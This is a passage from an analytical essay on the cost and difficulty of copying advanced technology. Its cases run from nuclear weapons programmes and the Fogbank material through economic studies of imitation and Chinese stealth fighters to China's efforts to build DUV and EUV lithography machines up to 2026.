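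MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute Iraq's difficulties to a lack of skilled people. But an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed Iraq's likely source of plutonium, leaving it with the harder task of enriching uranium. Dennis notes that Iraq used the same type of machine the Americans had built for this during the Second World War, which surprised intelligence agencies that had expected it to start with more recent methods. Iraq's case therefore shows that purchased equipment needs skilled people to run it, but not how far Iraq's designers would have got with enough fissile material.

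Libya bought from Khan, who by then was selling nuclear technology abroad. Dennis writes that Khan apparently promised it a complete system for producing weapons. It never arrived in full, and Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. The country had a history of buying advanced Western arms that its forces could not operate. Libya gave up the programme in 2003, so its ability to use the system was never tested. The contrast with Pakistan still suggests that documents and equipment are much more useful to a country that already has trained engineers, as Holloway found for the information that spies gave the Soviet Union.

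### The case of the centrifuge

The history of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, is the best evidence that a country can develop nuclear technology without teachers. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, studied this history and argued in 2014 that several states had built simple centrifuges largely without foreign help. According to Carrigan, Iraq's centrifuge engineers were able to use specifications from a 1960 report by the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe.

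Centrifuge work still needs some tacit knowledge, as Iran's technicians found when they handled the parts with bare hands, but a programme can survive such mistakes. An enrichment plant uses many identical machines, so losing a few does little harm, and engineers know within hours whether a new one runs. They can learn the missing skills by trial and error much faster than people who must work for years towards a single nuclear test.

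The evidence also depends on what counts as "simple". A country that accepts a slow, inefficient machine has less to learn than one that wants to match the best, and the same may be true of bombs. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, published in The Independent, Mackenzie and Spinardi accepted that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, and that South Africa had done so to some extent. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, had argued in the 1970s that even a small group could build a bomb once it had the material. He later signed a more cautious assessment, which said that such a group would need specialists from several fields, including people who had done the practical work before.

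### Whether the bomb can be uninvented

If making a bomb depends on living people's skill, that skill could disappear. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if countries stopped designing and producing nuclear weapons for about two generations, the tacit knowledge might vanish. Engineers could still build a bomb, but they would have to reinvent part of the work, even with complete records. They compared this effect to friction, since a disarmed country that decided to rearm would need more time and others would have a better chance of noticing.

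They named three limits to the idea. Everyone would still know that a bomb was possible, civilian industries would preserve some of the skill, and a simpler route to a crude weapon might exist. Uninvention in their sense would therefore delay the building of new weapons for an unknown length of time. Ritchie (2023) reaches a similar view in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. He treats a nuclear arsenal as the product of a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs, which a country can take apart. But he accepts that a state determined to rebuild its weapons, whatever the time and cost, could probably do so.

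Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argues that the skill is spread over many specialities and changes form instead of disappearing with its last experienced practitioners. A laboratory that stops testing weapons still employs chemists, metalworkers and programmers, who develop new ways to answer the questions they used to answer by testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi's own evidence supports part of this, since the machinists and production workers they describe had skills that the fifty designers did not. It is less clear whether the new skills can do everything the old ones did.

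The American government ran into this problem with Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The factory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stopped making Fogbank in 1989. About ten years later the government decided to refurbish the warheads and needed more of it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of how the factory made Fogbank, and that almost all of the experts had retired or left. The difficulties in making it again delayed the refurbished warheads by a year and cost $69 million.

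The engineers built a new plant to match the old one, but its product was not good enough. An article in the Los Alamos laboratory's weapons journal later explained one reason. The raw material had once contained an impurity that turned out to be essential, and a modern cleaning process removed it. The original makers had not known they depended on it. Their specification set a maximum for the impurity but no minimum, so their successors would not have learned that it was needed even from perfect records.

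The Fogbank case gives some support to both sides. The United States had invented the material and still had samples, documents and some former staff, but it had to work out again how to make it, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect. It succeeded by using better instruments and people with related skills, who came to understand the process better than the original makers had, which favours Sims. However, this took a rich government with a large weapons industry, unlike the conditions MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined in a world without nuclear weapons.

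### Trusting a bomb without a test

The Fogbank engineers could compare the new material with the old, but a government with an untested bomb has no such check on whether the whole weapon works. The Nth Country physicists thought their design was credible without a test, but that an untested hydrogen bomb design would not be. Later countries progressed quickly to the hydrogen bomb, but they tested theirs, so their progress doesn't show that a country could build one without testing.

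The historical record suggests that a simple first bomb is fairly likely to work. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that other countries' first tests all seemed to have worked, and they admitted that this counts against a strong version of their argument. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was a later exception and fell far short of the expected yield. South Africa built several bombs but never tested one, so its government had to rely on its engineers' word that they would work.

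A three-year halt in US testing from 1958 showed how easily such confidence can be mistaken. As older designers left, the younger ones came to trust their computer programs more. After testing resumed, one explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many weapons already in service. In 1993, during another halt, a participant in a discussion at Los Alamos predicted "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons".

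A copier can therefore have a plausible design without being able to build the bomb, or have a bomb without being sure that it will work. Three able physicists could produce a plausible design from library sources in a few years. National programmes needed hundreds or thousands of people to build a bomb, even when they had someone else's plans. To be sure that it would work, they needed a test or the judgement of people who had seen many tests, and no country could get that judgement from documents.

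## When imitation is cheap: measurements and theories, 1977 to 2020

The Soviet government wanted the B-29 and the atomic bomb badly enough to pay almost anything for them, so its projects are a poor guide to what copying normally costs. In the late 1970s, economists began to measure the cost of copying in ordinary companies.

*Technology transfer by multinational firms* (Teece, 1977) studied an easy case, in which the owner of a technology wants the transfer to succeed. Teece measured the cost of a transfer by adding up the value of all the resources needed to get a manufacturing technology from plants in one country working in plants in another. A later paper, *The Market for Knowhow and the Efficient International Transfer of Technology*, relates this cost to how much of the knowledge is written down. It also argues that know-how is hard to sell to a stranger under contract, which is one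 reason multinational firms move it between their own plants. A copier whose rival refuses to help has neither a contract nor an internal transfer to rely on.

### What firms paid to copy

In 1981 Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first study of what it costs rivals to copy a new product. Mansfield later summarised it in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. The three collected figures on 48 new products from large chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States, choosing both firms and products more or less at random. They counted every cost from applied research to prototypes, factory equipment and the start of marketing, and considered only legal copying.

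Copiers spent on average about 65 per cent as much as innovators and took about 70 per cent as long. But few products were close to these averages. For about half of all the products, the copier spent either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent of what the innovator had spent. The times varied even more, with about half either below 40 per cent or above 100 per cent of the innovator's.

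The Tu-4 falls within this range. It took 72 per cent as long as the B-29 to reach its first flight, and somewhere between 90 and 112 per cent as long to reach its hundredth aircraft. Mansfield's team measured the time until a product went on sale, which is closer to the hundredth aircraft than to the first flight.

A copier probably avoids more research than the 65 per cent figure suggests, because both firms had to build a plant and launch a product. If the innovator spent half its money on the plant and the launch, and the copier spent the same amount on them, the copier would have spent only 30 per cent as much as the innovator on research and development (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65).

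About one product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to invent, even though the copies were no better than the originals. Mansfield found that in many of these cases, long experience of making related products had given the innovator know-how that its rivals lacked and that patents did not disclose.

Drugs were different, because a rival could often work out what an unpatented drug contained and start making it quickly and fairly cheaply. Patents therefore raised the cost of copying drugs by a median of about 30 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for chemicals and 7 per cent for electronics and machinery. For two of the unpatented products in the sample, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the innovator would have had to disclose a secret.

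The study's obvious weakness is that the innovators had to estimate the cost of copying 14 of the 48 products, because no imitator had yet appeared. They may have overestimated it. But leaving these products out could have made copying look cheaper than it was, since they may have lacked imitators because they were hard to copy.

### Why small mistakes can ruin a copy

Another reason some successes are hard to copy is that they depend on many choices that affect one another, as Rivkin (2000) argued about business strategies in *Imitation of complex strategies*. His model includes only the number of choices and the extent to which they interact. It leaves out the usual obstacles, such as resources that a rival cannot obtain. The same reasoning applies to a machine with many parts.

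Suppose a machine has 100 details, and a copier gets each one right with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The chance of getting them all right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. If the copier makes a tenth as many errors, so that the probability for each detail is 0.999, the chance rises to about 90 per cent.

The careless copier makes one mistake on average. If each detail contributes separately to the machine's worth, a copy with one mistake is still about 99 per cent as good as the original, so the mistake alone does not make copying hard. Copying is harder when details depend on one another, because one mistake can then keep correctly copied details from working properly.

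The table shows this for a simplified version of the model, in which a detail works as it did in the original only if the copier also got right every other detail it depends on. Each figure is the average share of details that still work.

| Chance of copying each detail correctly | Details independent | Each depends on 9 others | Each depends on all 99 others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 35% | almost 0% |
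| 95% | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The first two rows also illustrate a result from Rivkin's *Reproducing Knowledge* (2001), which compares a rival copying a firm's success with the firm itself, which knows the details better, repeating that success elsewhere. If the firm gets 95 per cent of the details right and the rival 90 per cent, both do well when the details are independent, and both fail when every detail depends on all the others. The firm has a large advantage only when the details are partly interdependent, where 60 per cent of its details work, compared with 35 per cent of the rival's.

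Interdependence also makes mistakes harder to repair. If the details are independent, a copier can change one at a time and keep every change that helps. But *Imitation of complex strategies* shows that firms improving a complex strategy this way soon get stuck on what Rivkin calls a "local peak", where every small change makes things worse although a much better arrangement exists. For example, if an aircraft builder uses skin that is too thick and cuts down the frames to fit it, correcting either one alone spoils the fit. A copier can't try every combination either, because 100 yes-or-no choices allow about 10³⁰ of them.

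A copier is much better off with a test that shows where the mistakes are. If an inspection finds nine out of ten mistakes and the copier corrects them, an error rate of one in a hundred falls to one in a thousand, and the chance of a perfect copy rises from 37 to 90 per cent. Tupolev's engineers could test this way because they could lay each Soviet part beside the American one.

A test that shows only whether the whole machine works is far less useful. If one detail out of 100 is wrong, the copier has to check at most 100 details. But if two are wrong and correcting only one makes no visible difference, the copier may have to check as many as 4,950 pairs. With three mistakes, the number of possible combinations rises to 161,700.

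The model probably overstates how hard engineering is, because in it the copier understands nothing about why the original works. An engineer who knows what a part is for can often replace it with a different one. Designers also limit interdependence on purpose, as IBM did with its instruction set.

### The advantage of backwardness

Scholars of international security mostly assumed that states could copy one another's weapons. Many followed the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who argued that a backward country has an advantage because it can borrow technology that others have already paid to develop. A state that copies a weapon saves on research, avoids the inventor's dead ends, and can spend the savings on improving the design. Kenneth Waltz, one of the best-known theorists in the field, expected the major powers' weapons to end up looking much the same.

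Gilli and Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons used to be easy to copy but have become too complex. In the First World War, a car maker could switch to aircraft engines within a year. They think a copier now needs laboratories, test facilities and skilled workers that civilian industry lacks. They also think the necessary knowledge has become mostly tacit and is spread across whole organisations. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the later F-35, so a single defector from the F-35 project could reveal only a fraction of what its engineers know.

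Their best example is a submarine propeller. A spy ring led by John Walker helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its very quiet propellers, but making them required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any Soviet industry had. Stealth aircraft need similar precision. One became visible to radar because three screws were not quite tight and stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch.

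Gilli and Gilli illustrate how fast complexity has grown with the number of components in a combat aircraft, which they put at hundreds in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. These figures are hard to reconcile with the B-29, which flew in 1942 and had roughly 105,000 parts, though different sources may count parts differently. The growth of software is clearer. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 had 1.7 million and the F-35 5.6 million.

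They also ask why any state would pay to invent weapons if copying were so easy. One possible answer comes from the firms Mansfield studied, which routinely launched products that a rival could copy for two-thirds of the cost, mostly because they expected to profit even after imitators appeared.

### The Dreadnought and the F-22

Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two cases. In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship with turbine engines and only large guns. It had the firepower of two or three older battleships. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships. Its shipyards had known about the idea of an all-big-gun battleship since 1903 but kept to obsolete designs until late 1905, because the head of the navy, Alfred von Tirpitz, feared that costlier ships would lose him political support.

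Germany still matched the *Dreadnought* within three to five years. By 1911 even German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines, some better than British ones. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets, which Gilli and Gilli take as a sign that the two fleets had similar technology. Hit rates also depend on training, distance and visibility, so the detailed comparisons of turbines, armour and rangefinders are better evidence.

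The second case is the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. China began work on a rival in the late 1990s and had far more help than Germany. Between 2007 and 2011 Chinese hackers gained access to about fifty terabytes of data on Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999 and hired engineers who had worked for Western aerospace companies. Russian experts taught Chinese workers to assemble the Su-27, an older fighter that China was building under licence.

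China's J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, but Gilli and Gilli judged it clearly inferior to the F-22. They thought its sides and rear were too visible to radar, and Chinese media reported problems with its flight-control software. Its worst weakness was the engine. China spent about $22 billion developing a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015, and one blew up in a ground test in 2015. The J-20 entered service with an older, weaker Chinese engine, so it could not supercruise, meaning fly faster than sound without afterburners, which use a lot of fuel. At one point, the Chinese engines in a copy of the Su-27 had needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours, compared with every 400 for the original.

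China saved little time, since the J-20 and the F-22 each took about twenty years from the start of the project to entering service. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20, against $143 million for an F-22, and call this a saving of 14 to 20 per cent, but the saving on those figures is 16 to 30 per cent. These are prices for a single aircraft, so they are a poor measure of how much research China avoided.

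They also point out that, according to a study made six years after production of the F-22 stopped, the United States would have had to spend $10 billion to restart it. But much of that money would presumably have gone on tools and suppliers, so the figure is better evidence that the industrial base matters than that tacit knowledge does.

### How well the comparison holds up

Some of the contrast between Germany and China must come from their different starting points rather than the complexity of what they copied. Germany lacked experience with warships, but it had some of the best heavy industry in the world. Six inches of armour from the German steelmaker Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches from its British competitor. Gilli and Gilli themselves credit much of Germany's success to Krupp and to the German chemical industry. China's aircraft industry, however, had experience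 only with Soviet fighters designed in the 1950s and 1960s.

Japan is a better test, though Gilli and Gilli mention it only briefly. It was a leader in high technology in the 1980s and 1990s and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Its F-2 fighter, which it developed from the American F-16C, was still no better and cost at least twice as much to produce. This supports their claim that a strong civilian industry is no longer enough.

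Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange in the same journal, and Gilli and Gilli replied. Horowitz was one of the scholars they had criticised. He had written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and warned that military technology could become increasingly "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products.

The disagreement depends partly on how strong a claim one attributes to Gilli and Gilli. According to the summary of their article on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center, imitation "no longer saves time or money", which goes further than their own cost figures allow. In the article itself, they claim only that a rising power cannot catch up at a fraction of the cost and time, and they do not predict that China will fail. In a later publication for the NATO Defense College, they wrote that the difficulty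 has grown especially for ships and aircraft that must face capable opponents. This narrower claim is easier to defend and is compatible with Horowitz's view that simpler or more commercial technologies spread quickly.

### What China has fielded since

In November 2018 China put Russian engines back into three of the four J-20s it flew at its main air show, which Gilli and Gilli took as a sign that Chinese engines were unreliable. According to the commentary site 19FortyFive, the J-20 now flies with the Chinese WS-10 engine and can supercruise. Another article on the site, *Forget the J-20 and J-35A*, describes the rapid growth of China's stealth fleet and the arrival of a second stealth fighter, the J-35A.

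Commentators disagree about how good these aircraft are. *Forget the J-20 and J-35A* rates both below the F-22 and F-35, and *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (Gargagliano, 2025) dismisses the idea that China has caught up. National Security Journal finds that the gap between the J-20 and the F-35 has narrowed significantly. Outsiders cannot settle this, because governments keep the radar visibility of their aircraft secret and no J-20 has met an American stealth fighter in combat.

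China seems to have overcome much of the engine problem that Gilli and Gilli relied on so heavily, but it took more than twenty years and many billions of dollars, as one would expect from their argument. China also benefited when the United States ended F-22 production in 2011, which gave it a fixed target to match, although American industry went on to build the F-35.

Using such an aircraft well is a separate problem. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports on a study in which the analyst Ecklebe argues that Chinese experts focus too much on the technology of American stealth warfare and too little on strategy and tactics. If so, China may have copied the aircraft more successfully than it has copied American skill in using it.

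Both sides of the dispute also considered artificial intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz suggested that military uses of AI might spread quickly because private companies lead its development, which would limit the advantage of moving first. But he allowed that commercial AI might be harder to adapt to military use than many people expected. Gilli and Gilli leaned towards this second view, since armed forces would have to integrate AI into complex weapons by trial and error. They were discussing the difficulty of putting AI into a weapon, which is a different problem from matching a rival's AI model.

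## China's attempt to build advanced lithography machines, 2002 to 2026

Soviet engineers could photograph the layout of an American chip, but the photographs didn't show how the factory had made it. Chinese chipmakers know how to run a modern factory but cannot buy the best machines for lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML makes all extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which the leading chipmakers use for their most advanced chips. It also makes nearly all immersion DUV machines, an older type that prints with deep-ultraviolet light through a layer of water.

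China has been trying to build its own lithography machines since 2002. By late 2026 it was testing a few immersion machines in chip factories and had a prototype that, as far as outside reports show, had produced EUV light but no chips.

### How small a machine can print

A lithography machine shines light onto a mask that carries the circuit pattern, then projects a reduced image onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Developing the photoresist, like developing film, leaves the pattern on the wafer. The factory repeats this dozens of times to build a chip, and each layer has to line up with those beneath it.

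The smallest feature a machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on its optics. ASML gives the rule as

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers the rest of the manufacturing process. It cannot physically fall below 0.25, and is 0.3 in the table. High-NA machines are the newest kind of EUV machine and have larger optics.

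| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

The numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, so without the water, the same 193 nm light could print nothing smaller than 58 nm.

Chipmakers name each generation of chips after a length, such as 7 nm, but these names have been marketing for years and do not describe real structures, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. A factory can make 7 nm chips with immersion DUV through multipatterning, which divides a dense pattern among several exposures and places the lines of one between the lines of another. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with DUV and nine with EUV, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence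 of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024). Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world* suggests that a factory without EUV might need as many as a hundred steps for 5 nm chips.

Every extra step takes time and could ruin the chip. If each step ruined one chip in a hundred, 91 per cent of the chips would be intact after nine steps and 71 per cent after 34.

### Light from molten tin

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. To produce the light, lasers hit 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each about 30 micrometres across. They strike each droplet twice, turning the tin into a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius that emits EUV light. The power of this light source largely determines how fast the machine works. According to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history that ASML published, 250 watts allowed a factory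 to expose 125 wafers an hour.

The mirrors lose most of the light. If each one reflects about 70 per cent and the light meets eleven of them, only about 2 per cent reaches the wafer (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02). If the mirrors in a copied machine reflected 65 per cent, less than 1 per cent would reach the wafer, and the machine would need a light source more than twice as powerful to print at the same speed. The mirrors must also be extraordinarily smooth. According to heise online, if one were as large as the Earth, its biggest bump would be the size of a toy car.

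The stage that carries the wafer has to be just as precise. According to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, it places the wafer to within a nanometre and checks and adjusts its position 20,000 times a second.

### What ASML buys from others

According to VerWey, an EUV machine has 100,000 parts, roughly as many as a B-29, and involves 5,000 suppliers. ASML itself reportedly makes only 15 per cent of the machine. TRUMPF in Germany supplies lasers, and Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought for $2.5 billion, supplies the light source. Most makers of the photoresist are Japanese.

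Zeiss, the German optics company, is the hardest supplier to replace. Every ASML system since the late 1980s has used Zeiss optics, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. The optics in ASML's best DUV machines stand more than 1.2 metres tall and weigh over a tonne. Zeiss makes the EUV mirrors in a subsidiary that works only with ASML, and ASML owns 24.9 per cent of that subsidiary. These details come from *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which AI Futures Project, a group best known for forecasts about AI, wrote with the publication The Substrate.

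The division of labour limits what a copier can gain by hiring ASML's staff. Those employees know how the parts work together and what each one has to do, but most of the people who know how to polish the mirrors work for Zeiss.

### How ASML got there

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, presented some of the first images made this way in 1986, to an audience that seemed unwilling to believe him. Researchers at the Livermore laboratory had taken up the idea by 1988. The US government stopped funding the work in the mid-1990s, and in 1997 the chipmaker Intel led the founding of a consortium, EUV LLC, to continue it. The consortium committed $250 million to research at American national laboratories, and ASML joined in 1999.

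Nobody knew in advance that EUV would succeed. An industry task force in 1997 ranked it fourth among the technologies that might replace DUV. VerWey recounts that as late as 2005, a conference speaker predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." ASML tried liquid xenon in the light source before settling on tin. Chinese engineers today already know that EUV works and that tin is a good choice. This is the kind of advantage Wiener described for the atomic bomb.

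Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) dates ASML's first working EUV prototype to 2001. ASML's own history, by Hofman, says the company only assigned a small team to build one that year and shipped the first prototypes in 2006. Researchers in New York State used one to make test chips in 2008. ASML shipped its first production system in 2013, and the first phones containing chips made with EUV went on sale in 2019. The time from first prototype to phones on sale was therefore 18 years by Reuters' account and 13 by Hofman's. The shorter figure is probably the better guide for China, because Hofman is more specific about what existed in 2001.

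ASML spent most of those years making the machine fast and reliable enough to pay for itself. Zeiss solved the problems with the mirrors sooner than ASML had expected, but the light source remained so far below its promised power that customers attacked ASML over it at conferences. In 2012, its customers Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed a total of $6 billion in return for shares in ASML.

### Nikon and Canon

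The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon led the world in lithography sales in the mid-1990s and faced no embargo on parts, but neither brought an EUV machine to market. Canon first invested heavily in X-rays and Nikon in electron beams, but neither technology replaced DUV. Both companies then pursued EUV with support from the Japanese government and alongside Japanese makers of light sources. In 2007 Nikon said its first two EUV machines would go to Intel and a Japanese joint venture. But Canon gave up in 2009, and Nikon followed in 2011 as costs rose.

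Nikon and Canon's failure is imperfect evidence of how hard the machine is to build, because they had less access than ASML to the best-funded research. The US government prevented EUV LLC from licensing its technology to Japanese lithography companies, though Nikon and Canon could buy parts. The consortium's former head later wrote that the restriction had kept strong competition from developing.

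Even so, Nikon and Canon had long experience of making lithography machines and some of the best suppliers in the world, and China started with neither. China instead has a proven design to aim at and a government that will keep paying, whereas Nikon and Canon, as companies, stopped developing EUV when it cost more than they could expect to earn from it.

### SMEE's slow start

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) opened in 2002 as the main company in a state programme to build a 193 nm machine without immersion, a type that ASML had been selling since 1998. The programme fell well short of that goal, and the government started another in 2008. In the early 2010s SMEE earned about $50 million from a simpler DUV machine, then dropped it because too few customers wanted it. Its lasting success has been in packaging, the stage after a chip leaves the main production line, where machines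 need much less precision.

SMEE built a prototype of its 193 nm machine in 2011. AI Futures Project finds that the machine never sold in any quantity, while Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that it was in mass production by May 2025. Both say that SMEE's next machine, an immersion model for 28 nm chips, existed mostly in announcements. A claim appeared online in 2023 that SMEE had finished the immersion machine, but it soon disappeared.

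A December 2025 contract gives a better idea of what SMEE could deliver. The government paid the company about $16 million for a machine with a resolution of 110 nm that aligns layers to within 15 nm. ASML's best immersion machine aligns them to within 2.5 nm and processes 330 wafers an hour.

SMEE also lacked customers who would help it improve its machines. A new lithography machine gets better when a chip factory runs it every day and reports what goes wrong. A TSMC director described his company's engineers and ASML's as "one team". Chinese chipmakers had no reason to give SMEE this help while they could buy a better machine from ASML. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that academics had checked the domestic machines but no chipmaker had dared to switch one on in its factory.

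### Export controls and repeated exposures

In 2018 the United States began pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China. ASML says no customer in China has ever received one. From 2022 American controls covered much more chipmaking equipment, and Dutch rules now also restrict the better immersion machines.

Chinese companies had already bought many DUV machines and kept buying the types still allowed, about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, used multipatterning on such machines to make 7 nm chips. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that SMIC made these chips with equipment stockpiled from ASML, though they attracted much attention as a sign that the controls had failed. They show how much a skilled factory can get out of an older machine, but are very little evidence of whether China can build one.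 SMIC has also tried to make 5 nm chips this way, but AI Futures Project writes that too few of them work.

Factories that use ASML's machines depend on its engineers to help install and maintain them. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban selling immersion machines to five Chinese companies and servicing the ones they already have. It had not become law by August. Chinese factories have been preparing for such a ban by hiring outside engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market.

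The controls gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they had lacked. Domestic suppliers provided about 10 per cent of the equipment Chinese chip factories bought around 2022 and 35 per cent in 2025. Their share passed 40 per cent for etching and thin-film deposition but was 18 per cent for lithography, mostly in machines for older chips and packaging. All these toolmakers had the same government and customers, so the difference is good evidence that lithography machines are unusually hard to copy.

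### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. It filled nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. After failing to match that size, the team made the prototype many times larger to get more power. It was crude but good enough for testing. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

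According to the report, former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse engineering, and the work would have been nearly impossible without them. China had been recruiting semiconductor experts abroad since 2019 with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. It mainly targeted recently retired engineers born in China, because they knew the technology and had fewer professional ties to ASML. One recruit received an identity card in a false name when he arrived, then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases.

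The best-known recruit is Lin Nan, who now leads a light-source team at a Shanghai institute. Reuters calls him ASML's former head of light source technology, but AI Futures Project describes him only as a former research scientist at ASML. Someone who ran the whole programme would know far more about its failures than someone who worked on part of it. ASML says it gives only selected employees access to its EUV knowledge, so a single recruit may bring only a small part of it. Gilli and Gilli made the same argument about defectors from the F-35 project.

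The engineers in Shenzhen had less to examine than Tupolev, who had three complete bombers. Nobody has reported that they ever had a whole EUV machine. They salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through companies that hid the real buyer. They also used restricted parts from Nikon and Canon in the prototype. About a hundred recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera films each desk, and anyone who reassembles one successfully gets a bonus. This is a sensible way to acquire tacit knowledge, since the exercise shows at once whether a trainee has understood the part, but it teaches much less about how the supplier made it.

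The optics are the main reason the prototype lags behind ASML's machines. A state institute in Changchun fed EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational, but the optics still needed significant refinement.

The report rests on unnamed sources. In *China's EUV “breakthrough”?*, the editor van Gerven (2025) objected that hundreds of laboratories could produce EUV light if they tried, and that the light is useless without proper mirrors and masks. He also noted that the report left out the wafer stages and measuring equipment. Asia Times reported that the Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, dismissed the story as a reflection of Western unease. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China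 is developing its own EUV lithography. His statement supports the existence of the programme but does not establish how good the prototype is.

### Fifteen watts

More is known about Chinese light sources, because several groups have published figures. ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600 watts. According to Tom's Hardware, a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by a different method. Lin Nan's team converts 3.42 per cent of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5 per cent.

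In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source. It said that 90 per cent of the components were Chinese and that mass production was three to five years away (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). If speed were proportional to power, Hofman's figure of 125 wafers an hour at 250 watts would fall to about 7.5 at 15 watts. With nine EUV steps to a chip, one machine running day and night would finish about 20 wafers a day, provided its mirrors were as good as Zeiss's and its source never stopped. The true figure might be somewhat higher, since part of the time goes on moving wafers, which takes no longer at low power.

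In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Korean specialists suggested that Chinese groups publicise such early results because state projects have to show something for their money, and announcements attract more of it. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thought China might also want to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. He added that a Korean company had also made an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, which means little for commercial production.

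### Immersion machines from Shanghai

China is much closer to a usable immersion machine. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing one from Yuliangsheng, a company founded in 2022 with links to the electronics firm Huawei. According to the specialist news service TrendForce, such machines usually need at least a year of adjustment before they are stable enough for production.

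In late July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had started manufacturing immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. The next day Potkin's Reuters report, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state shareholders had set it up in 2023 with about $1 billion in capital, and it had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Potkin's source said the machine needed more testing and was still far from matching ASML's.

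Later reports give different numbers. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines. In September the Financial Times reported a target of 12 machines by the end of the year but attributed it to Yuliangsheng, as TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) notes. The two companies share an address, so these may be different counts of the same machines. Even 12 would be less than a tenth of the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML delivers in a typical year.

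Calling this "mass production" is also generous, because the machines are still on trial. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase wrote that a factory needs yield, speed, accurate alignment and reliability over thousands of runs, and that a handful of machines does not show any of these. Aishengna has published no figures for speed or alignment. Chipmakers have been testing the machine on simpler products than the AI chips it is meant for, and SMIC still relies on ASML.

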